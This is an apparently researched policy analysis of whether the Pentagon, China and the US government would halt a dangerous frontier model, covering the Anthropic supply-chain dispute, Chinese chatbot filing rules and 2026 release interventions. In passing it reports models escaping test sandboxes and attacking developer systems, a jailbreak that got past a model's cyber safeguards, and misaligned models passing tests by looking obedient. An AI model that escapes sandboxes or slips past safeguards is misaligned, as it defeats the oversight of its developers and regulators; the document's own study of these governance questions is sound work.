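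Most staff use these models through GenAI.mil, an internal website that the department opened in December 2025 for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. The site first offered Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). Staff can use all three for sensitive but unclassified work such as planning documents and travel forms. More than 1.3 million people had adopted the site by May, according to *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That figure is a poor measure of dependence because it doesn't separate people who have reorganised their jobs around a model from people who used one once.

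Models on classified networks do more consequential work. Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model on these networks in June 2024. It ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose and rank targets. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to add products from seven other companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX (which had bought xAI) and the start-up Reflection. Oracle soon joined them. The department did not say what it would pay the companies, and some had not yet signed a formal contract, according to the Miami Herald.

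### What the contracts contain

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from the four 2025 contracts, which the news site obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Besides selling software, the companies agreed to tell the department how their upcoming models were likely to perform, comment on its AI strategy and take part in simulated crises with its staff. The department could brief them on its missions and plans so that they could refine their models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A February 2026 amendment allowed OpenAI's engineers to work alongside combat commands.

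The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. This could help a government that was considering a halt, because its defence officials might learn of a dangerous model before anyone else outside the company. But Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that the companies have a conflict of interest in forecasting the risks of models they sell. She said the forecasts so far have had little evidence behind them and have focused on risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race.

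An updated version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would seldom decline an instruction. Biddle (2026) reports conflicting accounts of this clause in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract does not include it. However, the lawsuit had requested only final documents, and none of the pages were labelled as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew that statement a few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

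It is uncertain whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause, but its own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for it. The Pentagon could have innocent reasons to ask. For example, developers train public models to refuse questions about explosives that an army engineer asks every day. A soldier also can't rely on a tool that may refuse a request in an emergency. But once a model is on a classified network, its developer can see little of what users do with it, and the model's refusals are one of the few remaining limits on its use.

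### The quarrel with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security agencies but still prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. It refused on the 26th. These dates come from a later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

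On 27 February President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. This label lets the department exclude a product from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it. The label is normally used for products that governments fear a foreign adversary will tamper with, and Anthropic says the United States had never before publicly applied it to an American company. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September.

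OpenAI agreed terms for classified networks on the same day as Trump's order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI says its agreement also forbids mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon may have objected less to the two limits than to Anthropic's insistence on deciding what they meant. The Pentagon itself, quoted by Fortune (2026), said that the military must be able to use technology "for all lawful purposes".

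Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. Her order blocked the punishment but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department under the other law, a 2018 statute on the security of government purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems.

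On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the label is unlawful under one statute and valid under the other.

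In its petition, Anthropic complains that the ruling lets the defence secretary exclude a contractor without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That would be alarming for companies that want to refuse a Pentagon request, but it could also be useful for restraint. The developer of a misaligned model need not be hostile, and the ruling would let the department remove the model without proving hostility. The power covers only the systems of the department and its contractors, though, so the company could still sell the model to everyone else.

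### Replacing one supplier

The Pentagon did not stop using Claude when the president ordered it to. The United States began bombing Iran the next day, and the military kept using Claude there because Claude was part of Maven, according to a Washington Post report cited by Paige McNamee of Capital Brief. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations off Claude. Reports of work with Mythos at the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, appeared in June, more than three months after the order.

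Changing the model is fairly easy, and most of the work is in rebuilding what people have built around it. A Reuters report of 19 March, carried by the radio station WDEZ, said engineers had written many of Maven's automated tasks with Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Staff would lose agents they had made to search large collections of data, and some went back to searching by hand in Excel. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, expected security approval for a replacement system to take 12 to 18 months.

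Some staff "slow-rolled" the change, in the words of one Pentagon technologist, and the chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, hoping the two sides would settle. A government that halted a model for safety reasons might meet the same resistance from people who found it useful and had never seen it misbehave.

The change still went faster than Saunders expected. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven had switched months earlier. He expected to finish by the end of the month, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 11 October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, as Stan reported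 in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026). Sankar sells the software, so his claim about the impact is less reliable than his claim about the date. If he was right about the date, the replacement took about seven months from the order and missed its deadline by less than six weeks.

Accounts differ on how much quality the Pentagon lost. In March an IT contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model available and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. Michael had led the fight against Anthropic, so he had a strong interest in calling the change a success. But both accounts may be accurate, because OpenAI and xAI had released better models in the meantime. If so, dependence on any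 single developer would be short-lived, provided its competitors keep improving.

One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes at home, with a private Claude subscription, as in four hours on government systems. The ban probably explains little of this difference, because GenAI.mil had never offered Claude and the official complained mainly that the site could not run agents or read email.

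Seven months is tolerable in a contract dispute but could be far too long if a model is dangerous. If investigators had found in February that Claude was misaligned, the military would have faced the same choice between switching it off immediately, which would have meant losing part of its targeting system during a war, and running a model it distrusted until a replacement was ready. In the actual dispute it kept using the model, but nobody had suggested that Claude was about to escape human control.

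### Doing without frontier AI

The department replaced Claude with other frontier models, so the episode does not show what it would lose without any of them. One indication comes from Sankar, who said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. To plan 1,000 strikes every day by the old method, an army would need 14 such teams in rotation, or 700 planners. If it has since given those people other jobs, it could not quickly bring them back.

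Sankar's figures probably exaggerate how much time the army would lose under a halt. He has a product to sell, and much of the time saved may come from ordinary databases and image-recognition software, which the army could keep. The Pentagon's Maven project began work on image recognition in 2017, years before chatbots. A planner who lost only the language model might need several days instead of four hours. That delay would be serious in a war, but planning would still be faster than under the old method.

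Defence agencies would suffer that loss only if the government withdrew every frontier model. If training stopped, they would keep the models they already have, so their objection would be that rivals could get ahead. Michael expressed this worry when he said that the Pentagon would have put its troops at a disadvantage if its only supplier had fallen behind the frontier.

Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, whatever one thought of Anthropic, and the department now buys from several companies. This makes it easier to stop using one faulty model. If four suppliers share the work equally, withdrawing one interrupts a quarter of it. But the same policy spreads frontier AI to more offices and staff, so an industry-wide stop would disrupt more work the later it came. Such a stop might be necessary if the fault came from a training method that all the developers use.

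### Who needs whom

A $200 million contract over two years is worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026, the month of the break, Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, so the contract could have supplied about 0.7% of it. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, which made the share 0.5% or less. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in about $400 billion in 2025, which made it 0.025%. All four contracts together could cost the government $400 million a year, roughly 0.04% of a defence budget of nearly a trillion dollars.

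These shares leave out sales through other companies, such as Palantir and Amazon, and agencies' secret purchases. They also understate the Pentagon's power. Hegseth first said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, which would have cost the company far more than losing its own contract, because many of America's largest companies supply the armed forces. Anthropic maintains that the law covers only the use of Claude in work for the department. A company unsure whose version would prevail might well have given in. Anthropic did not, which is some evidence of how little it needed the military's money.

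The developers could do without defence revenue, and the department does not depend on any one developer. Both still have reasons to work together, since developers want the government's goodwill on export licences, permits and regulation, and the department wants early access to the best models. But because frontier developers don't need the revenue, a defence ministry has less financial leverage over them than over a maker of fighter jets, which may have few other customers. If the ministry wanted a company to change a model's design for safety, threatening to cancel the contract might not be enough.

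### France and Israel

Other countries have tried to limit their dependence on a supplier they don't control. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. France thus accepts weaker models in return for independence from Washington, and a French government could also halt its military's model without foreign permission.

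Israel's case resembles the Pentagon's, except that the supplier was the one to withdraw services. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 had moved the data soon after the first report and planned to transfer it to Amazon. Copying stored data is easier than rebuilding a targeting system, so the two cases can't be compared on how long it takes to switch suppliers. But in both cases the agency turned to a competitor instead of giving up the activity its supplier objected to.

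Europe's regulators have little say over defence purchases of AI. The European Union's AI Act excludes defence, as Constantin points out in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). The Act's conditions on civilian uses therefore don't protect a European army from a faulty system, so the army's own officials have to find any faults.

### Would a military customer accept a halt?

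The Pentagon's request for models that refuse as little as possible suggests that it would resist, as does its punishment of a company that tried to withhold two uses. The officials and suppliers closest to the decision also give little weight to warnings about AI. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI might cause human extinction, Michael dismissed the warning, and Sankar blamed such fears on a "doomsday cult". In the terms of the formal models, they would put the chance of disaster close to zero, so avoiding even a small loss of capability would be reason enough to continue.

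On the other hand, the Pentagon gave up Claude, the model many of its staff preferred, in wartime and accepted months of disruption, so it isn't captive to its supplier. But it dropped Claude to have fewer limits on its use of AI, and other companies were ready to take over. A halt for safety would require it to accept more limits, perhaps with no replacement. The episode is therefore good evidence that the department can cope with losing a leading model, but weak evidence that it would choose to give one up because the model might be unsafe.

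Armed forces have their own reason to fear misalignment, because they depend on obedience. Hegseth would not let a company's contract terms restrict how he used his weapons. A model with its own aims would be a much worse intrusion, and a commander who caught one disobeying an order might remove it faster than any civilian regulator would. But such a model is hard to catch if it rarely refuses requests, because it looks obedient.

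Civilian leaders might also overrule the military, or the reverse. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that in early September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described Anthropic and Trump as "in tune", while Michael insisted that the label still stood. In a separate decision that summer, the government had suspended and then restored two newer Anthropic models. If departments disagree over whether to halt a model, the one that uses it most will probably argue hardest to keep it.

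### What secrecy hides

The published contracts omit much of the information needed to settle the matter. The department redacted the descriptions of later products it had ordered and the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no section of that name, which could mean that the companies agreed to less oversight or only that The Intercept has yet to receive their classified-network contracts. Intelligence agencies disclose even less than the armed forces.

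Secrecy also makes Sankar's claim of no operational impact almost impossible to check. The Defense Department declined to discuss the details of the transition with Scientific American, and any records of planners missing targets or making more mistakes after the change are classified. Even developers may not know how their tools are used. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Hundreds of Google employees warned their chief executive in a letter that harmful uses of classified AI could occur without their knowledge.

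The missing records could just as well contain cases of restraint. An agency that found a serious fault in a model might withdraw the model quietly to keep adversaries from learning of the weakness. Outsiders would then overestimate how attached defence agencies are to their models, because they hear about new contracts and public quarrels but not about a system switched off on a classified network.

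## China: state promotion with political control of content

China promotes AI with national plans, public funds and cheap electricity. It also tests what chatbots say before the public can use them, so it has years of experience holding back products it wants to succeed. But the tests mainly protect the Communist Party's rule, so they are only indirect evidence of what Beijing would do about a model that might escape human control.

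### Plans and targets

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry by the same year. According to Caixin Global (2026), the industry passed 1.2 trillion yuan ($174 billion) in 2025, five years early, though officials decide which companies count as part of it.

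The "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aims to spread AI through the economy. Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan* describes the goal as integrating AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. The State Council described it more narrowly, as the uptake of smart devices, AI agents and similar products.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 promises "extraordinary measures" for AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In the translation published by EUCLERA as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government says it will study the feasibility of very large computing clusters, manage computing power as one national network and explore "pathways towards general AI". Most of the AI chapters, however, are about putting AI into factories, clinics, schools and government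 offices.

### Funds, vouchers and data centres

In June 2026 Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported that Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan on a national network of data centres, most of them run by state telecoms companies. At least 80% of the technology would be Chinese, according to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026). But Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) says that officials had given the same figure in January 2025, as a projection of total investment over five years. That is roughly $60 billion a year, whereas the largest American cloud companies were set to invest $760 billion in 2026.

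The state also invests through "guidance funds", which Wang describes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. A national fund puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private investors usually run. The national funds can wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Nearly a quarter of the capital that guidance funds invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies.

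Smaller companies can get vouchers for renting computing power. Shanghai's vouchers cover up to 80% of the rent, according to Tom's Hardware, but the German think tank MERICS puts the average at 10–30% of a purchase. Some larger funding figures are not specific to AI, such as the state science budget cited in China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports private spending figures from company accounts.

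| Support | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| National data-centre network | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) | Projected investment over five years | Trivium China |
| Guidance funds, all industries, to the end of 2024 | 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) | Committed, not all paid in | Wang |
| Three rounds of the national chip fund | 687 billion yuan ($98 billion) | Size of the funds, which invest over years | Wang |
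| National AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) | Size of the fund | Wang |
| Science and technology budget, 2025 | 1.24 trillion yuan ($170 billion) | Budgeted for all sciences | China Banking News |
| Shanghai's computing vouchers | 600 million yuan ($84 million) | Allocated | Tom's Hardware |
| Alibaba's investment, year to March 2026 | 126 billion yuan ($18 billion) | Spent | BOFIT |

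Only the last row shows money that was certainly spent, and a private company spent it. BOFIT cites a Rhodium Group estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese companies did.

Electricity is cheaper in China's western provinces, and the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme encourages companies to do their computing there. Companies proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them not in the west. Wang reports that many centres have since stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work.

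Those chips are still weaker than American ones. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, engineers said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced foreign chips in other countries. But Chinese leaders have pressed developers to use domestic hardware, according to USCC (2026), a commission that advises the American Congress, and they held back most of the Nvidia H200s that Washington had agreed to sell. Beijing is therefore willing to slow its own developers for a goal it values more, in this case independence from American suppliers.

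The government has also let many AI companies fail. Roughly 80,000 closed in two years, according to a count Wang cites. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour and removed the ride-hailing company Didi's apps from app stores, although both were national champions.

### The content rules

China already had rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes when ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules for generative AI that would have required everything a model produced to be true and accurate, a requirement no developer could have met. The final version, the Interim Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, required only effective steps to improve accuracy. The law firm White & Case calls the Interim Measures China's first administrative regulation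 specifically on generative AI services.

The regulator kept the political requirements in the final measures. A model's output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to subvert state power or split the country. The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company or an army can therefore train any model and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

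Since September 2025, regulators have also required companies to mark AI-generated text, images and sound with a visible label and a hidden one in the file's data. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports stricter enforcement this year, partly because of the labelling requirement. Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026) lists ByteDance's Jianying and Jimeng AI among the penalised apps. Regulators also finished a rule on AI companions, which bans virtual partners for minors. They softened several other parts of the draft, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, from AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

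### One chatbot, from training to approval

The Interim Measures do not explain how to test a chatbot before launch, so a start-up would follow a 2024 technical standard, which became a national standard in 2025.

1. The company checks its training data. If more than 5% of the material from a source is illegal or harmful, it can't use that source. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen pieces of the data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
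2. It trains Magpie and builds a filter with at least 10,000 banned keywords.
3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and ethnic hatred to breach of copyright. It puts at least 1,000 of them to Magpie, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
4. It asks 300 questions that Magpie should refuse. Magpie must refuse at least 285.
5. It asks another 300 questions that Magpie should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Magpie may refuse no more than 15.
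6. The company sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, where officials put their own questions to Magpie. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to Beijing.
7. The CAC adds Magpie to its public list, and the company can open it to everyone. It must keep watching for banned content and retrain the model if some gets through.

The procedure is officially a filing, but it works as a licence because Magpie can't launch without it. Among the five degrees of restraint, it is a condition that delays release. Because of the fifth step, the company can't pass by making Magpie refuse every question that mentions politics. Magpie has to discuss Chinese history in the approved way, which is harder to achieve than refusal.

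The 31 risks do not include Magpie pursuing its own aims, so a misaligned model that had learned the approved answers could pass every step.

### How often Chinese models refuse

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated the questions 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter and more often wrong. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

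Developers probably trained the Chinese models to refuse political questions. Pan and Xu doubted that learning from a censored internet fully explained the refusals, because these models also refused more often than non-Chinese models in English, in which uncensored material is plentiful.

The refusal rate depends heavily on the questions. In January 2025 the American testing company Promptfoo gave DeepSeek's R1 model 1,360 prompts on subjects it expected the Chinese government to consider sensitive, and R1 refused about 85% of them. That figure shows how thoroughly DeepSeek had covered the forbidden topics, but an ordinary user would see far fewer refusals.

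Slanted answers are harder to measure because someone has to decide what is true. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government laboratory, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government claims as American models did. The laboratory works for a rival government, but its finding agrees with the independent studies.

Newer models behave the same way. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) asked Kimi K3, a leading 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to evaluate Xi Jinping and explain what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, when the army killed protesters. The model avoided both questions. HRIC gives no refusal rate, so its test can't show whether the censorship has grown or shrunk.

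### What compliance costs

Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, partly because the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), did not finish its rules until July. Approvals then came faster, and by the end of 2024 the CAC had listed 302 services, 238 of them that year.

Political training seems to reduce models' abilities very little. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics, and the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. If censorship had weakened these skills, the scores should have risen.

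CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that R1 wrote code with serious security flaws for 19% of ordinary requests, but for 27% of requests that said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an unintended side effect of political training rather than deliberate sabotage.

Compute is a much bigger obstacle for Chinese developers. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of GLM-5.5, Z.ai's next flagship model, to American limits on renting chips abroad and new barriers against distillation (training one model on another's answers). So a late Chinese release isn't by itself evidence of Chinese restraint.

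The filing system shows that the Chinese government will make the AI companies it supports wait when its rule is at stake. These delays have seldom threatened China's competitive position in AI.

### Chinese rules on loss of control

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least 2024. In September of that year, a safety framework drawn up under the CAC's guidance warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A second version in 2025 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 framework also recommended practical measures, such as a way for developers to restore an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework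 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A third version, from September 2026, covers agents and open-source models.

The 2025 framework is not binding, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, though such documents often preview later standards. The May 2026 guidelines on agents are more specific. Under them, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour, and the user keeps the final decision. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

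Other official texts say less about loss of control. The five-year plan calls for algorithm registration, security assessments and risk warnings, but its AI chapters do not mention loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no binding duties for developers, and a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term. The safety benchmark that the authorities began building in July 2026 targets problems such as data leaks and false answers (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

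Language adds to the uncertainty. At the World AI Conference, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that "safety" and "security" are generally the same word in Mandarin, and that "control" in Xi's speech covers more than preventing an AI system from going rogue. An official who promises controllable AI may also be referring to risks from foreign suppliers or dissidents.

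In November 2026 officials announced plans for safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). If binding, the standards would apply to training, which the 2023 measures do not cover. The reports give no date for the standards.

### Releases that companies held back

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but in August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company admitted it could not control how people changed the model once the weights were public. In October, Moonshot went further and removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. That cut the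 model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web.

The case closest to loss of control is MiniMax's M4. In tests, the model combined software flaws to escape from its sandbox (a sealed testing environment) and attack the company's own systems. MiniMax left some abilities out of the public version and offered them only to approved Chinese research institutions, according to Ma's December report, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (2026). DeepSeek had just published a policy with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Ma writes for the Global Times, a state newspaper with an interest in showing Chinese companies as responsible.

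In public, these were the companies' own decisions. Officials may have asked for them privately, but the heads of Chinese labs told the Asia Society that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Beijing is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model because it might escape human control. In August, Kimi K3 got around the controls of a UK AISI sandbox, and Moonshot published the weights of K3's successor less than three months later.

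The government has been more active about foreign access. In July officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas use of their best models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). According to CNAS (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. In October Beijing proposed export controls on top-ranked models, advanced agents and large computing clusters (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026).

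Foreigners could still use the models online. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television said the controls would apply to transferring the technology itself, and announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open release. Allowing online access makes sense if officials want to keep rivals from taking the technology. It would make little sense if their main worry were a model that might act on its own, since such a model could do harm from a server in China.

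### Would Beijing stop a capable model?

On one reading, China would stop a dangerous model sooner than other countries. The Party distrusts anything it does not control, and that would include a model that had escaped its developers. Officials would also already have a procedure for stopping it. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this argument in its title, and The Cairo Review essay lists other levers, including cybersecurity reviews, the allocation of computing power and informal instructions through Party channels. Trivium China believes the government puts stability ahead of near-term gains and is willing to slow releases. The 2021 campaign against Alibaba and Didi suggests that the leadership can also tolerate investor losses.

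On the other reading, China controls speech while racing to advance AI capability. Its binding rules apply when a company offers a model to the public, and the tests assess the model's answers. Officials dropped the demand for accuracy when developers could not meet it, which suggests they might also drop a demand that developers prove a model safe. The Cairo Review essay adds that Beijing needs talented engineers and private companies with room to experiment, so it has reason to use its powers sparingly. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against security. He concludes that officials did not see the open release of Kimi K3 and its predecessors as an unacceptable risk, perhaps because they trust their control of the domestic internet and value the goodwill that free models earn abroad.

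Each reading fits a different kind of model. If a public chatbot misbehaved visibly in China, the CAC could order it offline, and the company would almost certainly obey. The filing rules do not cover training runs or military systems, so there is much less reason to expect a halt to either.

China's best models have also trailed the American ones, so its government has not yet faced the hardest choice, which is whether to delay a release that would put China first. The pressure to go ahead would be greater if a Chinese company built a model that beat its American rivals. If a regulator refused a filing because of what a model might do, rather than the content it might produce, that would be better evidence of restraint than any of the frameworks.

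## American interventions in model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the American government barred foreigners from two leading AI models, and their developer switched them off for everyone. Two weeks later the government had another developer hold back a launch. The same administration was speeding up permits for data centres, buying shares in chipmakers and using AI in a war. Its actions that summer come closest so far to directly testing whether a government that promotes frontier AI would stop a world-leading model.

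### The order that the president would not sign

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The White House became more cautious in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. About 50 organisations were using the preview to repair their software. When Anthropic proposed to add another 70, the White House objected on national security grounds. It also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the added organisations and the government, so officials were partly protecting their own access.

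In May the Commerce Department agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails.

Trump called off the planned 21 May signing of an executive order on reviewing new models. He said America was ahead in AI and he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) also attributes the withdrawal to concerns about competitiveness.

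He signed a revised order twelve days later, on 2 June. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The final order allows 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Worries about the race with other countries therefore shortened the review by two-thirds but did not prevent it.

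The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in three steps.

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
2. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
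3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model to strengthen their defences before everyone else gets it.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorises a compulsory licence for new models. The order also promotes the models it proposes to review, by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

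The tests measure only what a model could do to computer networks, so the scheme would not cover a misaligned model with modest hacking skills. The NSA also has a stake in the outcome, because it reportedly uses Mythos.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

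At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive under export control law that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had written a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and it stopped getting replies at 9:59 p.m. Washington time.

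The letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to word requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass of its safeguards, and that no tester had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could build safeguards that nobody could bypass, and warned that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and open process set out in law.

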